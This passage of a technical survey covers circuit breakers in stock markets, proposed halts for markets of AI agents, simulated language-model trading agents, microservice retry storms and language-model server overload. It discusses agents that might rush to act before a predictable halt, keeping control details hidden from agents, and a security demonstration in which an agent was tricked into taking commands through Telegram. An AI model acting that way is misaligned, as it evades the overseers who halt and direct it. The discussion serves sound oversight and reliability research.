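The magnet effect is a rush to trade before an expected halt, which brings the halt closer. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which the effect appears even though every investor is perfectly rational.

An investor who has $100 and borrows $50 can hold $150 of shares. She can sell as prices fall, but only while the market is open. If it closes and the shares lose more than two thirds of their value before it reopens, she will owe more than she has. Investors in the model will not accept any chance of this, so as a halt approaches, everyone who has borrowed must sell enough shares to repay the loan.

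The buyers are the investors who were less keen on the shares to begin with, and they buy only at a lower price. In a simple version, where two groups disagree by a fixed amount about growth, the price that either group would set on its own is

S = D × e^((g − σ²)t)

Here D reflects the latest news about what the shares will pay, g is the growth the group expects, σ is the volatility and t is the time until the payout. Before the halt, the price lies between the two groups' values, and at the halt it drops to the pessimists' value. If the groups' growth forecasts differ by 4% a day and half a day remains, the pessimists' value is about 2% below the optimists'.

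Investors foresee this drop, so it affects prices before the halt. Chen and colleagues find that a breaker lowers the share price, raises its volatility and makes it more likely to reach the threshold. Volatility rises most when the pessimists hold little of the wealth, because at the halt a small group suddenly sets the price for everyone.

In the main version of the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day, so it resembles China's second threshold more closely than a US level 1 halt. The model also leaves out the jammed order systems and uncertain prices that halts are supposed to relieve, so it shows a drawback of halts but can't be used to weigh it against the benefits.

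Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, argue that trading halts can help. In a crash, buyers cannot tell when they place an order what price they will get. That uncertainty alone may deter buyers who think shares are cheap, which deepens the fall. A halt followed by an auction lets them see the likely price before they commit.

Evidence is mixed on whether a nearby halt or price limit draws prices towards it, which is called the magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange sped up their trading as the first halt of 27 October 1997 approached. In Taiwan, where daily limits capped each stock's movement, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this at the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet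 effect in Spain, where a stock that reached its limit went into a short auction instead of being stuck there.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that single-stock halts on Nasdaq helped the market find a new price, but trading afterwards was more volatile and more expensive than they estimated it would have been without a pause. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the market-wide halts of March 2020 had calmed trading. It found no significant magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. The halt of 18 March is a better test of the effect, though it is a single case.

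In a June 2026 SEC notice, the exchanges say that price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. Together, the studies suggest that a short halt with an orderly restart is fairly safe, but that it is risky to have a long halt triggered by a price move only slightly larger than the one that triggers a short halt.

### Proposals for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats the flash crash of 2010 as a warning about AI agents. It describes a future in which agents trade services with each other faster than people can supervise. For instance, two personal assistants might bid for the same hotel room, with one paying the other to give way. The paper calls such a market a sandbox economy and discusses how permeable its boundary with the human economy should be. If money and goods pass through freely, a crash among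 agents can spread to people. A separate currency for agents would partly insulate the human economy, but sealing the market completely would make it useless.

The same group proposes circuit breakers for these markets. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are concerned with groups of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any member. Their breaker would respond to measures such as:

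- a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents
- one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources
- the rate at which agents create new tools
- general volatility and other signs of risk across the system

The response would begin locally. The market could automatically raise the cost of transactions or impose rate limits on particular agents or parts of the market, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. A halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation could resume once someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

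The idea of raising transaction costs comes from the "Tobin tax", a proposed levy on financial trades to discourage rapid speculation. If each message cost a tenth of a cent, an agent that booked a hotel with 20 messages would pay two cents, while one that queried a service 100 times a second for an hour would pay $360. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that such charges have risks and downsides. It gives no numerical thresholds for any step.

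Reid and colleagues (2026) add a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action. They imagine an energy or insurance market in which shopping agents watch the same prices. One company cuts its price slightly, and a large share of customers switch to it at once. The company raises its price to cope, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. A delay would slow this cycle and give companies and regulators time to respond. A circuit breaker would monitor the whole market for mass switching and could slow or pause it.

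A uniform delay would not spread out the agents' actions, though. If a million agents decide to switch on Monday and each must wait a day, they all switch on Tuesday, possibly at prices that no longer make sense. The delay helps if someone uses the day to cancel or reconsider. Delays of different lengths might help more, because they would spread the actions over time.

### What happened when simulated agents traded

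Some agents already trade on ordinary stock exchanges. Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The paper reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models and finds that none describes an order limit enforced outside the model, or a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, a decision takes over four minutes, and the risk-management agents can intervene only by joining the discussion.

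Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. However, the code cannot place orders either, and a company that deploys one of these designs may add its own controls. US rules already require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that cancels unexecuted orders. But credit limits would probably not stop an agent from selling shares it owns.

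To measure the effect of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares of a company after an unsourced report that it was under investigation. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, usually all 300 shares. They then put hundreds of simulated agents that behaved like these models into a market for a single stock with a true value of $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

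The table gives the largest price fall, on average, with 400 agents that followed one model, DeepSeek. In the second test, a separate burst of heavy selling caused a crash that the agents could make worse.

| Control | After a fake headline | After heavy outside selling |
|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange-style price bands | 8.2% | 12.9% |
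| Loss and position limits on each agent | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange-style pause did not begin once in 300 runs with the fake headline. Arithmetic shows how a large fall can slip past it. Suppose the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then

(1 × 100 + 4 × 96) / 5 = 96.8

The bottom of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, and the price has not quite reached it. The band moves down as the price falls.

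The freeze worked better because it compared the price with its normal variation over one minute. When the fall exceeded three times that variation, ordinary software blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes without consulting a language model. The freeze also tripped falsely. In an hour without any shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

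For the results in the table, agents stopped trading when they reached their limit, a 3% loss. When they instead had to sell their shares at that point, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, as each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Portfolio insurance had worked in much the same way in 1987.

The simulation also casts doubt on the lower steps of the DeepMind proposal. The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares. When a single program sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6%. The agents did far more damage because they sold within one four-minute cycle. Each needed to send only one order, so a small charge per message or a rate limit on each agent would have had little effect, and the cap would have to apply to the group.

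These results depend on a simple market in which other traders know the stock's true value and the agents all run on the same cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash of at least 5% after the headline in 13% of runs, compared with every run when they shared a cycle. With 600 agents, the figure was 97%. This gives some support to staggering delays, but only up to a certain number of agents.

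### Who could halt agents with many owners?

The United States has many exchanges, which complicates the comparison with an exchange. Seventeen take part in the price-band plan, and they can act like a single operator because they have agreed on common rules that the SEC can enforce. In May 2010, the rules for single stocks were not yet uniform. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, other exchanges kept trading them, and orders could go to those exchanges instead.

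Whether agents have anything comparable depends on where they run. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company that owns every agent can stop them all. On a platform shared by several companies, the closest match to an exchange, the operator could hold the power to halt under terms that each company accepts when it joins. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to stop everyone, and a company can do little more than limit its own agents' actions and spending. *Virtual Agent Economies* similarly describes the boundary around an agent market as the result of many people's choices, which no single actor controls.

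Agents could also keep dealing with each other outside a halted marketplace, as the hotel-booking agents might do by email. Reid and colleagues describe a security demonstration in which researchers tricked an agent into accepting commands through Telegram, a messaging service outside its intended channels. An agent may also have passed part of its work to others before the halt. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for reliable records of delegated work, so that an overseer who stops one agent can also stop the tasks it has started elsewhere.

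Choosing a trigger for halting agents is also more difficult. A share price summarises what many buyers and sellers think a company is worth, and a 7% fall means roughly the same thing from one year to the next. The number of messages between agents is harder to interpret, since it could double because of a runaway loop or because concert tickets went on sale. A fixed threshold would also become outdated as ordinary traffic grows, as the 350-point threshold had by 1997.

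Agents that can predict a halt may rush to act before it. An agent that expects a pause in an hour has good reason to place its orders and use its share of the computing budget now. To prevent this, both DeepMind's researchers and Reid and colleagues would hide information about the controls from agents, whereas stock exchanges publish their exact thresholds. Secrecy would stop agents from timing their actions precisely, but an agent could still learn from past halts that heavy traffic tends to precede one. It would also make planning difficult for honest owners and prevent them from checking whether the operator had followed its own rules. A better lesson from the Chinese case may be to keep the first halt short and set the next threshold well away from the first, which reduces the reward for acting early.

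When an exchange halts, each trade has either gone through or not, but halting an AI agent can leave a task half done. For example, an agent planning a trip may have paid for a non-refundable flight but not yet booked the hotel. Barriers set in advance are better suited to actions that can't be undone. An operator would also need to decide beforehand which activity counts as non-essential, and might get that wrong.

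Neither set of proposals comes with a trial of a pause across a market of agents with different owners. The simulated market tests covered controls on agents that trade shares, and the tests of Airlock, the smart-home system described earlier, covered halts within a team under common control. A live trial on a shared platform would need to test the restart as well as the stop. Stock exchanges restart trading by gathering the waiting orders into an auction, but the proposals for agents contain no equivalent. If an hour-long pause ended for all agents at once, an hour of postponed requests could reach the same servers together.

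## Microservices: retry storms, circuit breakers and bulkheads

Large websites already have to cope with postponed requests that arrive all at once. Many consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call each other over a network. When someone opens a food-delivery app, one service might look up the account and call a second for nearby restaurants, which calls a third for delivery times. In *Fault Tolerance in a High Volume, Distributed System*, Ben Christensen (2012) reported that the service behind Netflix's apps received more than a billion calls a day and made about six calls to other services for each one. He calculated that if a service depends on 30 others and each works 99.99% of the time, failures will add up to more than two hours a month.

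### How retries multiply

A program usually retries a failed call, which works well if the failure was a brief glitch. In a chain of services, though, the retries multiply. In a worked example that Uber engineers published in September 2026, service A calls B, B calls C, and so on down to G, and each service retries a failed call once.

Suppose D starts to fail every call. For each request it receives, C calls D twice and then reports a failure to B. B calls C again, so C calls D two more times. A then does the same with B. For each request that reaches A, D receives

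2 × 2 × 2 = 8 calls

If every caller in a chain of services makes up to m attempts per request, a failing service d calls down the chain gets mᵈ times its normal load. With three retries, each caller makes up to four attempts, so a failing service three calls down gets 64 times its normal load.

These figures apply when D fails every call. If D fails only some calls, at random, most retries succeed and the services above it seldom need to retry.

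| Share of D's calls that fail | D's load compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 8 times |

Retries therefore add little load while a service is mostly healthy and a lot when it is close to collapse. An overloaded service fails more often as its load rises, so retries can raise its failure rate and lead to still more retries.

One remedy is a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of first attempts. With a 10% budget at every step, D's load is at most 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33 times normal. Most of the remaining excess comes from A and B, whose retries achieve little because C has already retried. If only C retries, D's load is at most 1.1 times normal.

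For that to work, A and B must be able to tell that the error began further down. Uber calls its solution error ownership. A service marks an error as its own only if the error started there, and callers retry only errors that carry the mark. According to Uber's *Driving innovation at scale*, this stopped an estimated 9.5 million needless requests during an outage in November 2025, and the average retry storm now reaches 2 services instead of 20. Uber is reporting on its own system, but its figures fit the arithmetic.

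Uber also calculates that if D succeeds 99% of the time, one retry raises the success rate of C's calls to 99.99%. This assumes that the retry also has a 99% chance of success. But in his 2008 slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Michael Nygard argues that faults in a remote program or network tend to last for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will very probably fail too. Even if failures are independent, retries limited by a budget help little in a serious outage. If D fails half its calls, a 10% budget allows 10 retries per 100 requests, 5 of them succeed, and the success rate rises from 50% to 55%.

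### When the overload outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original cause has ended, a condition engineers call metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a single server that can process 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends the request again, up to three times. For 200 seconds the clients send 20 new requests a second, and then the rate returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue is still full, and the server is doing almost no useful work.

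This happens because of the timeout. The server processes 10 requests a second, so a request that joins a queue of more than 90 will wait longer than 9 seconds. The client then sends a second copy, but the first stays in the queue, and the server spends time on answers that no client is waiting for. If clients send every request just twice, 19 arrive each second, nearly double what the server can process, so the queue stays long and the timeouts continue.

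Without retries, the same server would clear a queue of 100 requests in about 200 seconds, because the queue would shrink by half a request per second on average. With retries, the queue still empties eventually, because a long enough lull will occur by chance, but the expected wait can be extremely long. In the mathematical model, recovery time rises sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. A server that turned requests away at a shorter queue length should therefore recover sooner, but it would refuse some requests that it could have served late.

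Alvaro and colleagues also tested a rate limit of 8 arrivals a second, about 16% below normal, and the server recovered quickly. The limit is temporary, so it does little harm compared with an outage that might otherwise last for hours.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fault underlying metastable failures is a loop in which each part of the system sets back another part by trying to recover. These failures are usually described as overload that sustains itself, but the paper treats overload as only a symptom. For example, a client resends its unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order of arrival, so it often answers a copy of a request it has already answered while newer requests wait and time out. The loop leads to a lasting failure only if the order of work keeps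 favouring the harmful steps.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the server keeps first attempts and retries in separate queues and processes the first attempts before the retries. The server then answers new requests before they time out, so no further retries arise and the backlog clears without anyone having to refuse work. The method requires clients to label their retries, and new requests alone must stay within the server's capacity. In the example, 30 new requests arrive in each step and the server can handle 35.

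They also describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, in which the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell. Operators who watched only for a persistently long queue could miss such a failure. For retry storms, however, both papers describe much the same feedback loop, so the disagreement is mostly about how widely to define the problem and which part of the loop to break. The same loop can form in front of a language-model server.

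### Waiting before trying again

Clients can also wait before they retry. Under exponential backoff, the wait grows after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8. Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) notes that clients that fail together may also wait together and return in a cluster. Adding a random delay, called jitter, spreads out their retries. If 1,000 clients fail at noon and each waits exactly 10 seconds, 1,000 requests arrive at 12:00:10. If each client chooses a random wait between 0 and 20 seconds, the average wait is the same but only about 50 requests arrive each second.

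In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), AWS engineer Marc Brooker cautions that backoff helps with a short spike in load but often does nothing for a long overload. He gives the example of a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. A customer who gets an error and returns later still makes the same number of requests, and the other customers don't know that anyone has backed off. Backoff reduces the total work only when there are few clients and each finishes one request before starting the next, because a delayed retry then also delays that client's later requests.

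Exponential backoff ended the retry storm in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model because the surge was over and the server had enough spare capacity to handle the postponed work later. Postponing work doesn't help as long as first attempts alone exceed capacity, because the server has no spare capacity for it. This difference explains the apparent contradiction with Brooker.

AI agents can fall into either of Brooker's categories. If a worker in the research assistant waits for one search to finish before starting another, it will send fewer searches when it backs off. But if the planner keeps starting new workers while the old ones wait, backoff by each worker won't reduce the total number of searches.

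### The three states of a software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker stops calls to a service when too many of them fail. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Nygard's book *Release It!*, first published in 2007, with popularising the idea. Netflix later built the idea into Hystrix, a software library it released publicly in late 2012 (InfoQ, 2012).

The breaker is code between a program and a service it calls. As in electrical usage, "closed" means the connection works.

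| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The call goes through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The call fails at once without reaching the service | After a set wait, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A small number of trial calls go through | Success closes the breaker and failure reopens it |

According to Spring's programming guide *Circuit Breaker*, Hystrix by default opens the breaker when a 10-second window has at least 20 calls and more than half of them fail. If only 15 calls arrive, the breaker stays closed even if all of them fail. Once the breaker opens, Hystrix waits 5 seconds by default before letting one call through, according to Today Software Magazine. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise, the wait starts again.

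The half-open state prevents a flood of requests to a service that has just restarted. A reclosed power line, by contrast, takes up its load immediately. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a more cautious version that closes only after several consecutive successful trial calls. The wait before trial calls can also start at a few seconds and lengthen to several minutes if the fault persists. Microsoft recommends a manual override for services whose recovery time varies greatly.

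An open breaker benefits both sides. The struggling service gets some relief, and the caller receives an error immediately instead of waiting for a timeout. The caller still needs something to do instead. Christensen lists four fallbacks that Netflix used:

- an older copy of the data
- a default value in place of a personalised one
- an update saved for later
- an empty response, which the app could ignore

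Some of these fallbacks would be risky for agents. An app can leave a blank space where film recommendations should be, but an agent that gets an empty list from a search tool may conclude that no documents exist. An agent's fallback should therefore make clear that the search did not take place.

Breakers have drawbacks even when they trip correctly. IEEE Computer Society points out that a system with a breaker behaves in two very different ways, which makes it hard to test. The breaker may also slow recovery, because it blocks all calls to a service that could still handle some of them.

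Netflix has since stopped developing Hystrix. According to its page for the library, Netflix has shifted its focus from preset thresholds to methods that adapt to a program's measured performance, such as adaptive limits on simultaneous calls. The company still considers the ideas behind Hystrix valuable and recommends a newer library, resilience4j, for projects that need something similar.

### Separate thread pools and cells

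A breaker trips only after enough calls have failed, and a slow service can do a lot of damage before then. A typical server handles each request on a thread, which can work on only one request at a time. Imagine a server with 100 threads that receives 10 requests a second for film recommendations, along with other traffic. Normally a recommendation takes 0.1 seconds, so these requests occupy one thread on average. Then the recommendation service hangs, and each call waits 30 seconds before it times out. The requests would now need

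10 × 30 = 300 threads

Within 10 seconds, all 100 threads are stuck and the server can't even show a customer's account page, which doesn't use recommendations.

Netflix's solution was a bulkhead, which gave each service that the server called its own small pool of threads. If the recommendation pool has 10 threads, the hung service can block only those 10. Once those are all blocked, further calls for recommendations fail immediately, and the rest of the server keeps working. Christensen's example uses 10 threads even though only one or two are normally busy.

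Nygard applies the same idea to whole servers. If two services both depend on a third, each can have its own group of servers running that third service, so a surge from one doesn't harm the other. The drawback is that neither service can use the other's spare capacity. If each group can handle 50 calls a second and the two services send 70 and 20, the first group must refuse 20 calls a second while the second has room for 30 more. A single shared group with the combined capacity would serve all 90.

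Christensen wrote that Netflix's measures had a "dramatic effect" on its ability to withstand failures over eight months. But Netflix had combined bulkheads, in the form of thread pools, with breakers, timeouts and fallbacks, and Christensen gave no figures for any of them, so we can't tell how much the bulkheads contributed.

Some companies divide their whole system into cells, each serving a share of the customers. With ten equal cells, an overload in one affects about a tenth of the customers. Cells protect less well against failures with a common cause. If engineers install a faulty update in every cell on the same day, all ten can fail together, so it is safer to update one cell and watch it before changing the others.

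### Brooker's objection

Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, makes a more basic criticism of circuit breakers, which applies to systems with cells and to any service that divides its data into parts, called shards. He imagines a database that stores names from A to H on one machine, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. When a convention for people called Aaron comes to town and everybody tries to sign up at once, the A–H machine becomes overloaded, but Jane and Tracy can still use the other two.

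Suppose there is a breaker in front of the database, 60% of all calls are for names from A to H, and 90% of those fail. Then 54% of all calls fail, which is enough to open a breaker with Hystrix's default threshold. The open breaker also blocks the other 46%, which would have succeeded. With a threshold of 60%, the breaker would stay closed and would not reduce the load on the overloaded machine. Brooker concludes that breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures", whereas engineers divide a service into parts so that it can fail partially.

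One reply is to use a separate breaker for each shard, and Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several. The calling program then has to know which shard will handle each call. Brooker argues that callers mostly shouldn't know this, since it ties them to the inner workings of another team's service. The service could instead name the overloaded shard in its error messages, though that adds complexity. Separate breakers also have less data. If a program makes 50 calls in 10 seconds to a database with 100 shards, each breaker handles one call every 20 seconds on average and will almost never reach Hystrix's minimum of 20 calls.

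Another option is to let every first attempt through and restrict only the retries. Readers suggested to Brooker that a breaker could do this. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) compares their idea with a token bucket, a form of retry budget. jmason.ie's 2022 page of the same title quotes his definition, in which each successful call might add 0.1 tokens to a bucket of limited size and each retry might use one token. When the bucket has less than one token, the program stops retrying. A run of 1,000 successful calls therefore adds enough tokens for at most 100 retries. In a complete outage nothing refills the bucket, so the retries soon stop.

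Jane's and Tracy's requests would go through as usual in the Aarons example. Their only loss would be that a failed call might not be retried, if the Aarons' retries had already emptied the bucket.

Brooker simulated 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. Each client's circuit breaker, which blocked only retries, tripped at about half the intended failure rate because it estimated that rate from the client's own small sample of calls. When Brooker divided the same number of requests among 1,000 clients, the breakers tripped so early that the clients hardly retried at all. Token buckets, the other method in the simulation, started full and emptied too slowly to limit retries much.

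The simulation kept the service's failure rate fixed, whatever the load, so it can't show whether either method would prevent a metastable failure. It does show that the number of clients matters. A planner agent that starts a new worker with a full token bucket for each question might never reach its retry limit. A single bucket for the whole team would avoid this, but the workers would need to share a count.

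For most callers, a retry budget is probably the better answer to Brooker's objection, since it never blocks a first attempt and requires no knowledge of the shards. According to *Retry behavior*, AWS's programming libraries by default combine exponential backoff and jitter with a retry budget, in the form of a token bucket that successful requests refill. But a retry budget can't help when first attempts alone overload a service. Someone then has to reduce the load itself, as AWS's engineers did in October 2025.

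### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in northern Virginia that lasted from 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 14:20 the next day. The original fault accounted for less than three hours of it.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Several copies of a program keep DynamoDB's network addresses up to date. One copy had fallen behind and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no addresses in the region. Programs there could not open new connections to it until engineers restored the addresses at 02:25.

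The database's recovery then overloaded part of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 uses a management program that must check in with each physical machine every few minutes. Each successful check renews a lease, and EC2 can't start new virtual servers on a machine without one. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases kept expiring while it was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to restore them across the region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". Virtual servers already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones.

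This was a metastable failure. The database was healthy again, but the management program made no progress, for much the same reason as the server in Alvaro and colleagues' simulation. AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 04:14 and began restarting some of the machines that ran the management program to empty their queues. Every lease was back by 05:28. Because the engineers used both remedies together, it is unclear whether the rate limit alone would have been enough.

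Because of the limit, many customers who tried to start virtual servers received a "request limit exceeded" error. The backlog also spread to the program that distributes network settings to new virtual servers. With hours of delayed changes to process, the program fell behind at 06:21 and did not catch up until 10:36. Engineers began to relax the limits at 11:23, and EC2 was back to normal at 13:50.

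Google Cloud had a similar problem in June 2025. According to Google's incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, restarting programs overloaded a database they all used. The programs had no suitable random backoff, and Google started them more slowly. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

In the AWS outage, an automatic safety device also tripped when it should not have. Load balancers spread traffic across many servers and stop using any server that fails a health check. Some new servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternated between failing and passing their checks. The extra work slowed the checking system, which caused it to take whole groups of servers out of use and left some applications with too few servers to handle their traffic. At 09:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy servers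 came back into use.

AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It will also make the rate limit on the system that distributes network settings depend on the length of the queue. A similar cap on removals would suit a team of agents. If a planner replaces any worker that fails a check, limiting it to one replacement at a time would keep a faulty check from shutting down all four workers.

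## Language-model servers: an overload that retries keep alive

A language-model server can stay overloaded long after a surge has ended, much as AWS's management program did. A wasted request with a long prompt can occupy an expensive processor for about a third of a second just to read the prompt. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) deliberately overloaded such a server and traced what happened to the requests, to find out whether it helps to stop work on a request as soon as its client disconnects.

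### How a model server handles a request

The server ran vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. vLLM puts each new request in a queue and, when there is room, moves it into a batch, the set of requests that the graphics processor (GPU) works on together. The model first processes the prompt and produces the first token of the answer, a stage called prefill. It then produces the remaining tokens one at a time, a stage called decode.

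The GPU works in steps. In most of the tests, a step could process up to 8,192 tokens, so a typical prompt of 12,000 tokens needed at least two steps. vLLM can't cancel a step once it has sent it to the GPU. On a lightly loaded server, a typical request got its first token after about 0.3 seconds and its complete answer after 4.5 seconds.

### A surge of less than two minutes

Zhang and Wang tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. They first measured the server's capacity with each model, which was 2.78 requests a second for Qwen2.5. They then sent new requests at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and at 0.6 times capacity again for 12 minutes. If an answer was incomplete after 120 seconds, the client disconnected, waited up to 3 seconds and sent the same request again, up to three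 times.

During the surge, the excess over what the server can handle is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 times its capacity, which leaves a backlog that would take

1.7 × 107 ≈ 182 seconds

to clear at full speed. Requests at the back of the queue will therefore time out even if nothing else goes wrong. After the surge, new requests need only 60% of the capacity, so the other 40% could clear the backlog in about 455 seconds. But if every request times out and the client makes all four attempts, the load becomes

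0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity

and the backlog never clears.

The table shows what happened to requests sent to Qwen2.5 after the surge. An answer counts if it arrived within 14 minutes, and "cancellation" means vLLM dropped a request when its client disconnected.

| Retries | Cancellation | Requests answered | Return to normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 8 to 9 minutes |
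| Off | On | 89–91% | After 6 minutes |
| On | Off | None | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

The other two models also recovered only when retries were off. With retries on, they answered 28–38% of these requests with cancellation and none without it.

Smaller surges did less harm. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, which leaves a backlog of about 54 seconds, all three models recovered despite the retries. After a surge of twice capacity, with a backlog of about 107 seconds, Qwen2.5 did not recover, but the other two did. Each of these cases had only one run, but the results fit the idea that the risk of not recovering begins when the backlog approaches the 120-second timeout.

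### Why cancelling abandoned work was not enough

With retries on and cancellation off, the server completed answers at 95–98% of its capacity, but the clients had already disconnected. Cancellation ended that waste, yet the rate of completed answers fell to less than 1% of capacity. The traces of Qwen2.5 suggest a loop:

1. A client disconnects after 120 seconds, and vLLM drops the request less than half a second later.
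2. The client soon sends the request again, and it joins the back of the queue.
3. Attempts arrive at about 2.4 times capacity, or 6.7 a second. The queue grows until requests time out about as fast as new ones arrive, which happens at 6.7 × 120, or about 800 requests.
4. vLLM takes the oldest request first, so by the time a retry reaches the front, it has waited almost 120 seconds. The typical retry began prefill with less than half a second left.
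5. A complete answer takes several seconds, so the client disconnects before it is ready. The next request in the queue has hardly any time left either.

About 84–85% of the prompt tokens vLLM processed belonged to requests it later dropped. About half of that work was already on the GPU when the client disconnected, so vLLM couldn't stop it. None of it helped the next attempt, which had to process the same prompt again, except for a 2,000-token opening that all the prompts shared.

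Zhang and Wang also tried limiting each step to 2,048 tokens, which let vLLM cancel more of the abandoned work. This raised the share of requests answered after the surge from 13–16% to 22–24%, but service did not recover. Faster cancellation seems unlikely to solve the problem while retries keep reaching the front of the queue too late.

vLLM's standard count of prompt tokens also understated the overload. It includes a prompt only once the first token of its answer appears, so it missed between a fifth and two thirds of the prompt tokens that vLLM admitted after the surge. A circuit breaker triggered by this count would underestimate the load just when the server was wasting the most work.

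### Controls that restored service

Several controls did bring service back. Most of them ran in a proxy, a program between the clients and the server.

The retry budget rejected retries beyond 10% of first attempts and sent clients a wait time. A cap on vLLM's own queue rejected new requests when 100 were already waiting or running. Another version put the cap of 100 in the proxy and served the newest requests first when more than 50 were waiting there.

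The remaining control was request coalescing. When a retry arrives, the proxy checks whether the server still has an earlier attempt at the same request. If so, it attaches the retry to that attempt instead of queuing a second copy, and the client receives the answer from the beginning.

The table gives the results for the roughly 800 requests that each run sent to Qwen2.5 during the surge. A late answer is one that took more than 120 seconds.

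| Control | Did service recover? | Surge requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| vLLM's queue capped at 100 | Yes | 41% |
| Proxy cap of 100, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94%, many of them late |
| Coalescing | Yes | All, nearly half of them late |

The retry budget made room for later requests but rescued almost none of those from the surge. It also left unanswered 15–18% of the requests sent more than two minutes after the surge, in many cases because the proxy specified a wait of more than 120 seconds and the client gave up. Adding cancellation raised the share of these later requests answered on time to more than 99%.

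Capping vLLM's queue restored service fastest but lost the most surge requests. A client retried within 3 seconds of a rejection, so it could use up all four attempts in under 10 seconds of a 107-second surge. Longer waits between attempts might have saved some of the lost requests.

Serving the newest requests first works because they have the most time left before their clients disconnect. With the same cap in the proxy, serving the oldest first did not restore service, even when the proxy also rejected requests predicted to miss their deadlines.

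Coalescing lets a request keep its place in the queue. A request from the end of the surge has about three minutes of work ahead of it, so its answer should arrive during the client's second attempt. Of the later requests, 83–90% received an answer on time and the rest received one late.

Immediate cancellation prevents coalescing because it removes the earlier attempt before the retry can join it. When Zhang and Wang combined the two, the proxy attached no retries and service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this, since clients retried within 3 seconds. The proxy never had to cancel anything in those runs, so they don't show how well the method clears requests from clients that never return.

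A proxy can also combine coalescing with a retry budget, but it should check whether a retry can join an earlier attempt before it applies the budget. When the proxy applied the budget first, more than half of the retries it refused could have joined work the server already had.

To coalesce attempts, the proxy must identify which ones belong to the same request. OpenAI's Python library numbers its retries but does not label the request, so a developer has to add a label. Every attempt must also reach the same proxy, unless the proxies share records.

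The difference between a late answer and a lost one matters a great deal to an agent. Suppose a worker in the research assistant needs 40 answers from the model to finish, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost for good. The chance that it gets all 40 is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

Coalescing suits agents that can't continue without an answer, because a lost answer can waste all their work so far, while a late one might delay them by a few minutes. A retry budget with cancellation may be better for a live chat, where the user may have left after two minutes.

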